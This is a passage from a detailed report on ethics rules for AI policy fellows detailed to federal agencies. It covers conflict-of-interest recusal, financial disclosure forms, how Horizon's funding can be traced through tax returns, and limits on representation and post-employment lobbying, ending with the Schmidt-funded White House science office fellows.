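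For the last three months of the placement, only F's connection to L remains. No covered relationship applies, so the engineer has to decide under the general clause. The connection is indirect, and she may never have met the donor. But F provides 40% of N's money, F's main donor would profit if L did well, and the test could influence whether customers trust L's model. She should step aside if the donor's stake is substantial. Commerce would lose little, because it can easily give her another developer's model. If the donor held a tiny stake through a large investment fund, she could reasonably take part.

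Now suppose the office drafts a rule that requires all developers of frontier models to report their safety tests. Section 208 bars her from working on it until she sells her shares. After that, neither her former job at L nor her employment at N matters under the covered relationship test, because the rule has no specific parties. F's support for mandatory reporting is a policy view and gives her no reason to step aside. The donor's stake in L is a weaker concern here than in the test, since L's competitors would have to report too.

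She may therefore work on the reporting rule. She should raise the tie again if the draft comes to depend on a detail that matters especially to L, such as a size threshold that would exempt L but cover its rivals. A colleague could then draft the threshold while she works on the rest.

### Terms for the assignment agreement

An agency can deal with funder ties before a fellow arrives by adding terms to the assignment agreement. A term about information could read:

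> The sending organization will give the agency ethics official a list of every source that provided at least 10% of its income in either of the past two years. It will also disclose the original donor and any stake the donor holds in an AI developer, if it knows them. It will report changes within 30 days.

This term makes the general clause usable with little extra work, and the 10% threshold exempts small donors. The term would identify F and, if N knew about it, the donor's stake in L. But some donors value their privacy, N may not know who is behind a donor-advised fund, and an official may read too much into a famous name. Giving the list only to the ethics official would reduce the privacy problem.

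A stricter term could require recusal:

> The fellow will not take part in any contract, grant, investigation or model test in which a party is a listed funder or has received more than $1 million from a listed funder in the past two years.

Such a term would cover organizations that the impartiality rule generally omits, those that depend on the same funder as the fellow's employer. It could also rule out much ordinary work. By 2023 Open Philanthropy had funded the RAND Corporation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security, all of which advise the government on AI. It also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, so without a time limit the term would still bar a Horizon fellow from work involving OpenAI's models. Yet the term would not cover L, because F's donor invested in L but F never gave it a grant.

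An agency that wants to add ethics obligations to the Standards must issue a supplemental regulation that OGE agrees to. A standard clause for every detailee could look like a new ethics rule issued without that regulation, so a restriction that one fellow accepts in her own agreement is easier to defend legally.

The agency could instead settle the fellow's work in advance:

> The supervisor will not assign the fellow to tests of L's models or to contracts with L. A named colleague will do this work. The supervisor will review the arrangement whenever the fellow's duties or the list of funders changes.

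Supervisors already have the power to do this, and nobody has to decide whether the fellow is biased. The agreement would also give colleagues a written record of who handles L. But a small office may have no qualified colleague to name, and a supervisor who dislikes a fellow's opinions could use the same power to sideline her.

Commerce should use the first and third terms for the engineer. It could add the recusal term for N's largest funders if the list shows that their grantees often have business with her office. It should consult OGE before making that term standard.

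## Disclosing who pays the fellow

A fellow who fills in a federal disclosure form has to name the nonprofit that employs her, but not the foundations and donors that fund it. Usually only her agency sees the form. Anyone outside government who wants to know who funds her has to piece together agency records and tax returns, which often lead only to a fund that does not reveal its donors.

### Which form a fellow files

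The executive branch has two financial disclosure forms: the public OGE Form 278e, which anyone can request a copy of, and the confidential OGE Form 450, which the agency uses to check for conflicts of interest. According to OGE's *Application of the Financial Disclosure Requirements to Detailees* (2002), an IPA detailee must file the public report if her position fits a category in the Ethics in Government Act or is of "equal classification". The agency may require other detailees to file the confidential report.

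Under eCFR's *Executive Branch Financial Disclosure, Qualified Trusts, and Certificates of Divestiture* (2018), public filers include people in positions above GS-15, the top grade of the General Schedule. They also include people in positions outside that scale whose basic pay is at least 120% of the lowest GS-15 rate, or roughly $150,000. The engineer's $185,000 salary from N probably does not make her a public filer, because the test is based on the pay set for the federal position. If Commerce put her in an established position with a minimum salary of $195,000, she would have to file publicly.

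Some lower-paid positions also require a public report because of their confidential or policy-making character. Giving advice can be enough to meet this test. In one example in the regulations, OGE refuses an agency's request to exempt a GS-14 special assistant who analyzes policy options and makes recommendations to superiors. This category may now matter to more fellows. After a presidential order in June 2026, OGE (2026) issued guidance on filing extensions for employees in Schedule Policy/Career, a new class of career jobs with influence on policy. An agency that details a fellow to such a job should check whether she has to file publicly.

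People are exempt from filing the public report if the agency does not expect them to serve more than 60 days in any calendar year. A fellow on a 12-month placement does not qualify, because she will serve more than 60 days in at least one calendar year no matter when she starts. Her first report is due within 30 days of taking up the position.

Agencies generally require the confidential report from people whose jobs involve significant judgment, without close supervision, in decisions that affect outside organizations financially, such as those on contracts, grants or regulation. The engineer's tests could affect AI developers' sales, so Commerce has good reason to require the report from her. A fellow who does closely supervised background research might file neither form.

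### What the forms cover

| Subject | Public report (Form 278e) | Confidential report (Form 450) |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and other earned income | Each source above $200, with the exact amount | Each source above $1,000, without the amount |
| Shares and other investments | Each one worth more than $1,000, with a range for its value | Each one worth more than $1,000, without its value; diversified mutual funds are exempt |
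| Outside positions | Jobs, directorships, consultancies and similar roles; a new filer goes back two calendar years | The same roles, during the reporting period |
| Agreements | Future jobs, leave of absence, and continued pay or benefits from a former employer | The same, plus continued pay or benefits from a current employer |
| Major sources of compensation | A new filer names each source above $5,000 in a year | No such question |
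| Gifts and travel | Annual reports only: more than $480 in total from one source | Annual reports only: more than $480 in total from one source |

(OGE amended the $480 threshold in the second half of 2026.)

A funder appears on either form only if it has a direct tie to the fellow. If F gave the engineer a scholarship, hired her as a consultant or agreed to employ her later, she would have to name it. Without such a tie, she lists only N, because F's grants to N are N's income.

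The public form's question about major sources of compensation comes closest to identifying funders. A new filer must name anyone who paid more than $5,000 in a year for her services, even if the money went to her employer. A lawyer therefore names her larger clients as well as her firm. A foundation that gave a nonprofit a grant specifically for one fellow's placement was arguably paying for her services in the same way. But the engineer works for Commerce and provides no services to F, so she probably would not have to list F even on the public form.

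The change of employer at Horizon affected disclosure as well as conflicts. A 2022 fellow who lived on a scholarship grant and had to file a report would have named the source of the grant, while a fellow on Horizon's payroll who has to file names Horizon.

According to the eCFR, an agency may not demand more information from filers than the standard rules do unless OGE authorizes "supplemental confidential reporting", so Commerce would need that authorization to add its own question about funders. With OGE's written approval, an agency can also replace the confidential form with its own procedure. In one example, an auditor checks each new case for conflicts and signs a certificate before starting work on it. This would suit a fellow who tests models from a series of companies, because she would check for conflicts before every test.

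### The engineer's entries

With the job dates from the earlier example, the engineer's first confidential report would contain these entries:

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Income | Salary from L; salary from N |
| Assets | Shares in L |
| Outside positions | Employee of L until February 28; employee of N |
| Agreements | N will keep paying her, keep her in its benefit plans and take her back after the detail |
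| Gifts | Nothing, because a first report does not cover them |

On the public form, she would also give her exact earnings from both employers since the start of the previous calendar year and report her shares as worth between $15,000 and $50,000. If she later sold the shares, she would have to file a separate report of the sale within 45 days, which a confidential filer does not have to do.

The form shows the fellow's shares and her employer, which is most of what the agency ethics official needs to apply section 208. It does not help him decide whether F's connection to L should keep her out of a test, because neither F nor its donor appears on it.

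If Commerce gave her a waiver for her shares, the public might learn of it more easily, because OGE announced a plan in July 2024 to list the recipients of individual section 208 waivers in its online collection of disclosures. The plan does not cover recusals, so if she recused herself from work on L's models instead, her recusal would not be listed there.

### The agency's file

The assignment agreement is a better record of the placement than either form, since it should describe the fellow's duties and how the two organizations divide the cost. The IPA regulations in the eCFR require the agency to keep a copy of each agreement, including any changes, but let the agency decide for how long. They do not require the agency or OPM to publish a list of detailees or their employers.

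Audits provide some of the missing information. The National Science Foundation's inspector general, for example, published the number of people on IPA assignments in the agency's science directorates. But the count doesn't show who funds the sending organizations, and auditors have focused mostly on research agencies, whose detailees come largely from universities and laboratories.

Anyone can request an agreement under the Freedom of Information Act, though the agency may remove private personal details. Members of Congress can also ask for records, as Senator Chuck Grassley did about the Schmidt-funded fellows at the White House science office. But a requester first has to know that the placement exists, and the agency may no longer have the agreement if it keeps them for only a short time. Even a successful request may reveal little about funders, since the standard OF-69 form has no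 questions about them.

### What tax returns reveal

A nonprofit's annual tax return, Form 990, is public. It shows the nonprofit's income, spending, assets, board members, larger grants to other organizations, and the pay of its officers and highest-paid staff. The nonprofit lists its major donors on an attachment, Schedule B. A public charity, meaning one that draws on broad support or qualifies in another way, may remove the donors' names before releasing the return.

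Private foundations, unlike public charities, must publicly name their major contributors on their tax return, Form 990-PF, which also lists the grants the foundations paid. The usual justification for the difference is that a single family or company often controls a foundation, so it needs more outside scrutiny. Donors to a public charity have less control over it, and some might face harassment if the public knew which causes they supported.

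A charity's funders are therefore often easier to find through the funders' own returns. If F is a private foundation, its return lists its grants to N and names its main donor. The return would also show any shares in L that F owned, but not the donor's personal stake. A journalist who knew that N employed the engineer could identify F and then the donor, but would need another source to connect the donor to L.

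Grants from donor-advised funds cannot be traced this way to the original donor. The charity that manages the fund legally owns the money, so its tax return lists the grants as its own and omits who recommended them.

Returns also arrive late. Horizon signed its 2022 return on September 12, 2023, according to Civic Intelligence, a database of nonprofit filings. A fellow who began a 12-month placement in summer 2022 could have finished it by then.

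### Following Horizon's money

The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon received $2.9 million in seed funding from Open Philanthropy and then $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. The tax records confirm the $11.8 million but not its date, and they contradict the description of the $2.9 million.

The $2.9 million funded the 2022 class of fellows, before Horizon took over the program, and Good Ventures lists it as such on its website. Horizon's 2022 tax return reports too little income to include a gift of that size. Adding the two figures would therefore overstate what Horizon received.

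The public copy of that return has the word "RESTRICTED" where the donors' names and gifts should be, but another part of it gives away the size of the largest gift. To test whether a charity has broad public support, the tax rules count most donors' gifts only up to 2% of the charity's total support. The calculation for Horizon goes as follows:

- Total support was $11,937,990, so the limit for one donor was about $238,760.
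- Horizon reported $11,599,230 in gifts above the limit.
- If one donor exceeded the limit, that donor gave $11,599,230 + $238,760 = $11,837,990.
- If two donors had exceeded it, they would have given about $12.08 million between them, which is more than Horizon's total support.

One donor therefore gave $11,837,990, exactly the amount that Grantable lists for Good Ventures, so Good Ventures provided about 99% of Horizon's income in 2022. Horizon held $11.8 million in cash at the end of that year, so the money had already arrived. The 2023 date may come from the foundation's reporting period.

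Later years are harder to trace. The table combines Horizon's finances with the gifts that Grantable found in funders' returns.

| Year | Horizon's income | Horizon's spending | Largest sources listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | Good Ventures, $11.8 million (moved here from 2023) |
| 2023 | $4.4 million | $4.2 million | The Guardian of Angels Foundation, $125,000 |
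| 2024 | $13.1 million | $5.2 million | National Philanthropic Trust, $7.5 million; Vanguard Charitable, $3.4 million |

In 2024, three sponsors of donor-advised funds, the National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy, gave Horizon about $11.2 million. That is 86% of Horizon's income for the year, if the sponsors' reporting years match Horizon's. The National Philanthropic Trust listed the purpose of its $7.5 million as "HEALTH". Foundations that gave in their own names contributed far less. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, for example, gave $75,000.

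Grantable also lists $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. This cannot be right as listed, because Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund already account for all of Horizon's income that year. Even if the money came in later years, the gifts on Grantable's list would exceed Horizon's income from 2022 to 2024, excluding investment returns, by about $1.6 million. Some of the money may belong to another year, or the list may count a gift twice. Until someone checks the figure against the foundation's tax return, it is a poor basis for claims about Horizon's funding. Grantable also mislabels Horizon's own return as a Form 990-PF, when Horizon files the ordinary Form 990.

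Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it has "many donors". The returns don't show whether this is true, because one payment from a sponsor can combine gifts from several people. They also don't show how far Horizon has moved away from its first backers, because an existing donor can start giving through a donor-advised fund. Horizon is better protected against losing a donor than it was at first. It held $20.0 million in assets at the end of 2024, nearly four years of spending at that year's rate. Its costs have probably risen since then, as it has taken on more fellows and raised their pay.

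Donor-advised funds may also help Horizon keep its donors private. Only 2.8% of its income in 2022 counted as public support, while a charity normally needs about a third to pass the public support test. New charities get five years before the test applies, and Horizon's fifth year is 2026. A charity that fails can become a private foundation, which would have to name its major contributors. However, the tax rules have generally counted money from the sponsors of donor-advised funds in full, because the sponsors are public charities. Gifts made through these funds, whose donors are the hardest to identify, could therefore help Horizon pass.

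### What the organizations publish voluntarily

Horizon publishes a list of its fellows and their accomplishments, and Founders Pledge directs potential donors to it. TechCongress also announces where its fellows serve. This is more than the IPA regulations require agencies to publish, and it lets readers identify a fellow and her host and then ask the agency for her agreement.

Horizon also says it accepts no government or corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs, a fundraising information service. Such a policy would stop N from taking money from L, but not from L's founder or an investor in L, so it would not exclude F's donor. In its 2022 return, Horizon offered its financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy to anyone who asked, and said it applies conflict policies when selecting fellows.

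The clearest voluntary disclosure dates from before Horizon ran the program. For the 2022 class, Open Philanthropy published the total funding it had recommended, the names of the 15 fellows and where each one worked, so a reader could connect the funder to a fellow at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from a single page. Setting up Horizon as an independent nonprofit made the money harder to follow, because Good Ventures' later gift to Horizon was for "general support", which nobody can match to particular fellows.

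Horizon's tax returns occasionally name a fellow, but only because the fellow is among its highest-paid staff outside the leadership. The 2024 return names one who earned $120,956, though Grantable's summary does not show where the fellow worked. Some of Horizon's newest fellows earn $250,000 or more, so later returns may name several.

### Options for fuller disclosure

OGE is considering changes to both disclosure forms before their next renewal, due in August 2027. It has invited the public to a virtual meeting on December 10, 2026, according to *OGE Tweaks Form for Snooping on Officials' Ethics Files*, a page from the federal regulation tracker PRIA. Attendees could ask OGE to add a question about funders to the forms.

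OGE could add a question to the confidential form asking detailees to name any source that provided at least 10% of their employer's income in the past year. The engineer would name F, and only Commerce's ethics staff would see the answer. The main difficulty is that a fellow may not know her employer's finances, and a knowingly false answer on a federal form can be a crime, so the question should cover only what she knows. Adding it to the public form would be harder because Congress set most of that form's contents by statute. Commerce could also ask OGE to approve a supplementary question for its own detailees without waiting for 2027.

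**A duty on the sending organization.** Under the sample term in the previous section, the agency would ask N the same question, and N knows its donors better than the engineer does. The limit on extra reporting applies to people who file disclosure forms, which N does not. But each agency would have to negotiate its own terms, and a nonprofit with a choice of hosts might prefer an agency that did not ask.

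OPM could publish a register of detailees that lists each one's host office, sending organization, dates and division of costs. It already has the power to request reports from agencies, and agencies have most of this information in their agreements, so the extra work would be modest. The register would not name F, but it would show that N pays the engineer's whole salary, which is enough to start searching tax returns for the source of the money.

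The stronger objection is that naming fellows could harm them. Some work in security offices that do not publish staff names, and others might face abuse because of a controversial donor they have never met. Good candidates could decide that a one-year job is not worth the exposure. OPM could reduce these risks by listing positions instead of names and leaving out classified work. Fellows in Congress, who are subject to separate disclosure rules, would not appear in the register.

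**Public donor lists.** Congress could allow only nonprofits that publish the names of their major donors to pay detailees. This option would give the public the most information, but it also faces the most serious objections. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. The Court found that the rule burdened donors' freedom of association and was not tailored closely enough to its purpose. A condition on a voluntary program is easier to defend than a requirement for every charity in a state, but a court could still ask why the names had to be public when an agency ethics official could check them in private.

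Agencies could also lose fellows under such a rule. Some donors would stop giving, and others would switch to donor-advised funds, so Congress would have to decide whether a nonprofit could accept large gifts from people it could not name. Allowing those gifts would make the rule easy to avoid, but under a ban, a nonprofit with Horizon's 2024 finances would have had to identify the people behind as much as 86% of its income or turn the money away.

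A better first step would be to give the ethics official a confidential donor list and publish a register of positions. This would let the official check for conflicts and the public see which organizations pay for federal staff, without exposing donors who have no connection to the fellow's work.

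## Limits during the assignment and after it

A detailee keeps her job at the nonprofit throughout the assignment, but two criminal statutes, sections 203 and 205 of title 18, forbid her to speak for it to the government while she serves. Section 207 limits her contact with the government after she leaves, and for well-paid fellows the limit oddly depends on who paid for the assignment. A senior fellow who earned $250,000 at Commerce can probably lobby the department on most subjects the day after she leaves if her nonprofit paid the whole cost of her assignment, but she must wait a year if Commerce reimbursed the nonprofit.

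### Representing the nonprofit

18 U.S.C. § 205 (*Activities of officers and employees*) bars a federal employee from acting as "agent or attorney" for anyone before a federal agency, court or officer. It covers applications, contracts, investigations and other particular matters in which the United States is a party or has a direct and substantial interest. 18 U.S.C. § 203 (*Compensation to Members of Congress, officers, and others*) forbids the employee to seek or accept pay for such representation. The engineer therefore may not represent N, F, L or anybody else in these matters before Commerce or any other agency, even for free.

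The Department of Energy tells its IPA assignees that the ban on representing others concerns matters in which the government and the other party have, or could have, inconsistent interests. On that reading, the engineer could ask Commerce where N should send an invoice, but she could not argue that Commerce should pay it. The department also warns against attending meetings on someone else's behalf, so she should not sit beside N's director while he negotiates, even if she keeps quiet.

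Grants are the most likely source of trouble. In an OGE example, a detailee may prepare a grant application for her home institution, but a colleague has to sign and submit it because those steps, unlike drafting behind the scenes, count as representing the institution to the government.

Suppose N asks the Energy Department for $2 million to train people who test AI models. The engineer could draft the technical plan, but only outside office hours, because the Standards of Conduct reserve official time for official duties. She would also have to leave out anything nonpublic that she had learned at Commerce. N's director would sign and submit the application, answer the department's questions and negotiate the budget. If N applied to Commerce instead, the same division of labor would satisfy sections 203 and 205, but the engineer's own colleagues might judge a plan she had written. Commerce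 could reasonably ask her to stay out of that application altogether.

Agencies have set different limits on detailees' involvement in grants. By 2009 NIH, the government's medical research agency, required full-time detailees to step down as principal investigator, the researcher who leads a grant. It let part-time detailees sign an application as long as they did not argue for the funding. OGE's example is stricter about signatures, so a fellow should follow it unless her agency's ethics official advises otherwise in writing.

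Unlike section 205, section 203 covers pay for representation "either personally or by another". If N's director won the grant and N gave the engineer part of a success bonus, she could be taking pay for the director's representation, and N could be liable for offering it. Paying her after she left Commerce would not solve the problem, because she was a federal employee when the director did the work. Her ordinary salary does not raise this problem as long as it does not depend on the result.

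A fellow can also break section 205 by promoting her own fellowship. Each IPA assignment is an agreement between the nonprofit and the agency, so if the engineer urged her office, on N's behalf, to take another of N's fellows and repay part of the salary, she would arguably be representing N in a particular matter. She may tell Commerce that she would like to extend her own placement, because she is then speaking for herself, but N has to negotiate its own share of the cost.

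Both statutes have exceptions. The engineer may testify under oath and, with approval, represent her parents, spouse or child in matters that she has not worked on and is not responsible for. Section 205 also lets her represent a nonprofit group without pay if most of its members are current federal employees or their families, but not in a lawsuit or grant request. An alumni network of fellows would qualify only if most of its members still worked for the government.

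Federal employees on IPA assignments to outside organizations have more freedom. According to the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 205 to Employees*, they may represent the outside organization, even to their own agency, if the agency head includes this in the assignment. This permission does not cover the engineer, whose official work is for Commerce, not N.

### Shorter assignments

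Sections 203 and 205 place fewer restrictions on special government employees, who serve no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. OPM allows part-time and intermittent IPA assignments, so a fellow who advises an office two days a week could qualify. The sections restrict her even less if she has served no more than 60 days in her agency during the past 365.

| Length of service | Matters in which she may not represent others |
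|---|---|
| More than 130 days | Any particular matter before any federal agency or court |
| 61 to 130 days | Matters with specific parties that she worked on for the government, or that are pending in her own department or agency |
| 60 days or fewer | Only matters with specific parties that she worked on for the government |

A fellow who works two days a week serves about 104 days a year and passes the 60-day limit in her 31st week. Until then, she could present N's grant application to Commerce if she had not worked on it for the government. From the 31st week, she could no longer do so, but she could still present an application to the Energy Department. The engineer works full time for a year, so the strictest rule applies to her from the first day.

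### Talking to the nonprofit, other fellows and funders

Other rules limit what a fellow may tell people outside the agency. The Standards of Conduct forbid her to use nonpublic information for anyone's private interest, or to let others do so. Nonpublic information is information that she gains through her federal work and knows, or should know, is not available to the public. Disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority is a crime under section 1905 of title 18.

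The engineer cannot avoid contact with N, which handles her pay, benefits and leave. She can discuss these and her plans for returning, and she can describe her work in terms Commerce has already made public. She should not tell N which developer refused to share a model, what a model's unpublished scores are or what a draft rule contains. The same limits apply if N's program manager calls every month to ask how things are going.

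Other fellows present a harder problem, because they are often friends and many also work in government. Being on a federal assignment does not entitle a fellow at the State Department to read a Commerce draft. The engineer should share it only if her office needs to consult State and her supervisor agrees. She should keep such material out of any group chat for N's fellows and alumni, whose members may include congressional staff, think tank researchers and employees of AI developers.

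F may also want to hear from her. Foundations usually expect reports from the organizations they fund, and N will want to show what its fellows have achieved. N can report the general subject of her placement if Commerce has no objection. But she should not privately tell F where the testing rule is heading, because that would give F an advantage over other groups that want to influence the rule.

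She also needs to be careful how she uses her government title. According to the Department of Energy's summary, assignees may not use public office for the private gain of nonprofits they are affiliated with. N can mention the placement in her biography, but she should not appeal to N's donors as a Commerce official. A program that expects its fellow to represent it at events, as TechCongress did, should agree with the agency beforehand on which events she may attend and in what capacity.

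### Direction, supervision and money

Commerce directs the engineer's work, so N should not set her tasks or review her drafts. N may still decide her annual raise and, if the agreement allows, help approve her leave. Informal pressure is harder to prevent. N controls her salary and perhaps her next job, so a remark from its director that a donor cares about a certain policy could influence her as much as an order would. She should report such a remark to her supervisor or the agency ethics official.

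OPM's rules let a detailee assign work but not rate or discipline staff. If a civil servant on the detailee's project misses a deadline, a federal manager has to deal with it.

Leading a project also doesn't give her the power to commit government money. OPM's description of project leadership covers assigning work and setting milestones and completion dates, not spending. Only a contracting officer with written authority can sign a contract for the government. If the engineer told a supplier to start work, Commerce might refuse to pay because she had no authority to order it. She could still affect spending by writing technical requirements or ranking applicants, so the conflict rules apply even when somebody else signs.

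### Looking for the next job

Because the placement lasts 12 months, the engineer may need to look for her next job while still at Commerce. She must then stay out of matters that affect a prospective employer's finances, so how much work she gives up depends on the employer.

N's finances already count as hers, so talks with N about her return add no new restrictions. Talking with F about a job, however, would bar her from working on the grant program for which F is eligible.

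Job talks with an AI developer disrupt her work the most. If she discusses a job with M, a competitor of L, she has to stop testing M's models and stop working on the testing rule for frontier developers, because the rule would affect M's costs. She may also have to avoid testing other companies' models if the results could help M. These limits could rule out most of the work in a small office, so she has good reason to delay such talks until near the end of her placement.

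A fellow who files the public disclosure form must notify her agency ethics official within three business days of starting to negotiate for a job outside government. A fellow who files the confidential form has no such deadline but must still recuse herself. If she is helping to choose a contractor and a bidder contacts her about a job, procurement law can also require her to report the contact and either reject the job or step aside.

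### Moving to a federal job

OPM advises agencies against making fellows permanent offers. An agency that still wants to keep a fellow has to hire her through open competition or another legal authority, because the IPA provides no way to convert a detail. She should take no part in writing the job announcement or assessing other candidates.

Once Commerce appoints the engineer, section 209 bars N from topping up her federal salary. Under the eCFR, her detail ends as soon as she leaves N. If she resigned two weeks before her appointment began, she would have no authority under the IPA to work at Commerce during those two weeks. Her covered relationship with N would last for a year after she left, so she might have to recuse herself from N's grant applications.

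Open Philanthropy placed Lisa Einstein at CISA as an AI fellow in the summer of 2022. She became executive director of CISA's Cybersecurity Advisory Committee that year and later the agency's senior adviser for AI, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lisa Einstein to Lead Artificial Intelligence Efforts*. On August 1, 2024, CISA named her its first chief AI officer, Intelligence Community News reported in *CISA names Lisa Einstein first chief AI officer*.

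These accounts confirm her rise in about two years, but they do not establish who employed her in 2022, which legal route she took or when she became a federal employee. GovCon Wire's *CISA Names Lisa Einstein as Chief AI Officer* (2024) noted that her LinkedIn profile listed a staff fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists, so the federation may have been her sending organization. OPM's advice against permanent offers was relevant only if CISA took her on under the IPA. Her career is good evidence that a funder's fellow can reach a senior government post, but not that anyone broke a rule.

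### What section 207 restricts

Section 207 does not stop a former fellow from taking any job, as the Code of Federal Regulations makes clear. It mainly stops her from contacting the government on someone else's behalf in order to influence it. The four restrictions most relevant to fellows are:

| Subject of the restriction | Who has to obey it | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Matters with specific parties that she worked on personally and substantially | All former employees | Permanent |
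| Matters with specific parties that were pending under her official responsibility in her last year | All former employees | Two years |
| Certain trade and treaty negotiations | Former employees who took part in them | One year |
| Any matter on which she seeks official action from her former department or agency | Former senior employees | One year |

If the engineer tests M's model and later joins M, she can never argue with the government about that test on M's behalf. She can generally help M prepare behind the scenes if she uses no nonpublic information. A colleague can meet with the government instead, because the restrictions apply only to her.

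The testing rule for all frontier developers does not involve specific parties, so the permanent ban does not cover it. The engineer could help draft the rule at Commerce in May, join L in June and lobby Commerce about it the same month. Of the four bans, only the one-year ban for senior employees would stop her.

Procurement law bars someone who managed a contract worth more than $10 million, or made certain decisions about it, from accepting pay from that contractor for a year. Lawyers must also follow professional rules. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* explains that the District of Columbia's rules effectively require law firms to screen former government attorneys whose inside knowledge could help private clients.

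### The pay test for the one-year ban

Senior status depends mainly on pay. The threshold is 86.5% of the basic pay for level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. Level II pay is $228,000 in 2026, so the threshold is $197,220. Bonuses and local cost-of-living adjustments do not count.

Detailees need a separate test because their pay can come from the agency, the sending organization or both. The Office of Legal Counsel set one out in 2000, when the threshold was a pay level in the Senior Executive Service. With the current threshold, a detailee is a senior employee if her total pay is at least $197,220 and one of these conditions also holds:

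- The position she fills ordinarily pays at least $197,220.
- The agency supplements her salary, bringing it to at least $197,220.
- The agency reimburses her employer for at least $197,220 of her salary.

The table shows how the test applies to the engineer and to a senior fellow who earns $250,000, assuming that both have duties created just for the assignment and that neither receives a supplement.

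| Fellow's salary | Commerce repays | Total pay reaches $197,220? | Further condition met? | One-year ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $185,000 | $0 | No | No | No |
| $185,000 | $185,000 | No | No | No |
| $250,000 | $0 | Yes | No | No |
| $250,000 | $250,000 | Yes | Yes, through reimbursement | Yes |

The engineer earns $12,220 too little for the ban to apply, whoever bears the cost of the salary. The ban applies to the senior fellow if Commerce repays at least $197,220, or about 79% of her salary, so repaying half would not trigger it. But if she filled a position that ordinarily paid $200,000, the ban would apply even if N bore the whole cost.

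### Why the source of the money matters

The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that Congress had used pay as a simple proxy for responsibility. An agency that agrees to pay a large salary has judged the work to be worth that much, but a salary that only the outside employer pays reflects that employer's judgment, which may have little to do with the fellow's federal duties. For example, a professor might earn $250,000 at a university and do fairly modest work on detail.

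The Energy Department, which had asked for the opinion, wanted a narrower ban. It argued that some of its detailees did ordinary civil service work and were expensive only because their skills were scarce. The Office of Legal Counsel replied that ordinary civil service jobs can carry great responsibility, including arguing for the government before the Supreme Court. The office also wanted a clear rule that did not require agencies to assess each person's influence.

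The opinion acknowledged that its test could treat similar people differently. Suppose N pays one fellow $180,000 and Commerce adds a $20,000 supplement because her duties warrant $200,000. N pays a second fellow the full $200,000, and Commerce reimburses N for $20,000. The ban applies only to the first fellow, although both earn $200,000 and cost Commerce $20,000.

This result is hard to justify for AI fellowships. The ban exists because former senior officials can influence the people they used to work with, and that influence does not depend on who paid their salaries. The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned similarly when it decided that the ban covers a detailee in a senior position even if the government pays only part of her salary. Yet a nonprofit could pay a fellow $250,000 to advise an agency's leaders under a set of ad hoc duties, then have her lobby them as soon as she returned.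 Company staff in the older exchange program for technology workers could not lobby so soon, because the regulation treats all of them as senior employees regardless of pay.

The senior fellow's exemption is also less secure than the table suggests. In 2000 the statute referred to the rate of pay for a position, which the Office of Legal Counsel interpreted as the minimum the agency had decided to pay. The current regulation refers to a position for which "the employee is paid" at or above the threshold. A prosecutor could argue that a fellow with a $250,000 salary meets that description no matter who pays her. She could answer that "basic pay" means pay set by the government, and that any real doubt about the wording should count in her favor. OGE still has the Office of Legal Counsel opinion on its website, which supports her position, but she should get written advice before relying on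 it.

If the ban applies, its effect depends on where she works next. A former senior employee may contact her old agency on behalf of a university, a hospital, a medical research organization or a state or local government that employs her. N is none of these, so for a year a senior fellow who returned there could not ask Commerce to take N's next fellow. Another exception lets her provide purely scientific or technological information under procedures that the agency accepts. It might cover explaining a testing method, but not requesting funding.

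Senior status also brings a one-year ban on helping a foreign government influence US officials. This could affect a fellow who left to work for another country's AI safety institute.

### Getting advice before leaving

The engineer should ask Commerce's ethics official for a letter that lists the restrictions on her and the matters they cover. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, she could still be prosecuted if she follows that advice in good faith, but the Justice Department may take her reliance on it into account. A formal advisory opinion from OGE offers more protection, because the department will not prosecute someone who follows it in good faith.

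Attorney-client privilege does not protect what she tells an agency ethics official, so if she thinks she may have broken a rule, she should speak to her own lawyer first. Her next employer should also read the letter, because anyone who helps her make a forbidden contact can face the same criminal charge.

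## The Schmidt-funded fellows at the White House science office

In 2021, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, helped fund staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science. The office's work included possible regulation of AI, and Schmidt owned stakes in several AI companies. His money went through a nonprofit, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), because a company cannot pay fellows under the IPA. That arrangement can be lawful, but it is doubtful that OSTP met all the conditions for the one fellow whose funding details became public.

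### The money and the fellows

Politico first reported on Schmidt's ties to the office on March 28, 2022. More than a dozen officials in the 140-person office were his associates, according to extracts in a lawsuit by Protect the Public's Trust (2022), a group that includes former public servants. His philanthropy, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid two of the office's employees. In December, Politico reported that Schmidt had helped fund more than two dozen officials across the Biden administration. The money reached them through the Day One Project, which FAS started in 2020 to fill science and technology jobs in the executive branch.

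The Washington Times (2022) put all of these jobs in the White House, but its list of host agencies includes the Energy, Education and Transportation Departments. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, an investigation by a watchdog group highly critical of Schmidt, counted at least 24 fellows, at least six of them at the Energy Department.

Schmidt Futures was one of more than 20 backers of the Day One Project. It said it provided less than 30% of the project's funding, according to Schwerha (2022). It could still have given much more than any other donor. If it gave 29% and 19 others split the rest equally, it gave nearly eight times as much as each of them. But a 30% share spread evenly over 24 fellows would pay for only about seven of them, so describing all two dozen as Schmidt's employees is misleading.

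The Tech Transparency Project argues that Schmidt Futures understated its role. It cites a magazine article that credits Schmidt Futures with leading the creation of the FAS project, and notes that two Schmidt Futures executives spoke at the launch. The chairman of FAS had also served on a government AI commission that Schmidt chaired. These ties show that Schmidt Futures and FAS were close, but not how much money passed between them.

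### The email about one fellow

Schmidt Futures is operated by a Delaware limited liability company, Futures Action Network, and is not a charity, so it reportedly could not fund IPA positions itself. Its chief innovation officer, Tom Kalil, noted in a 2019 podcast that for-profit companies could not sponsor IPA fellows, and called the program "very underappreciated".

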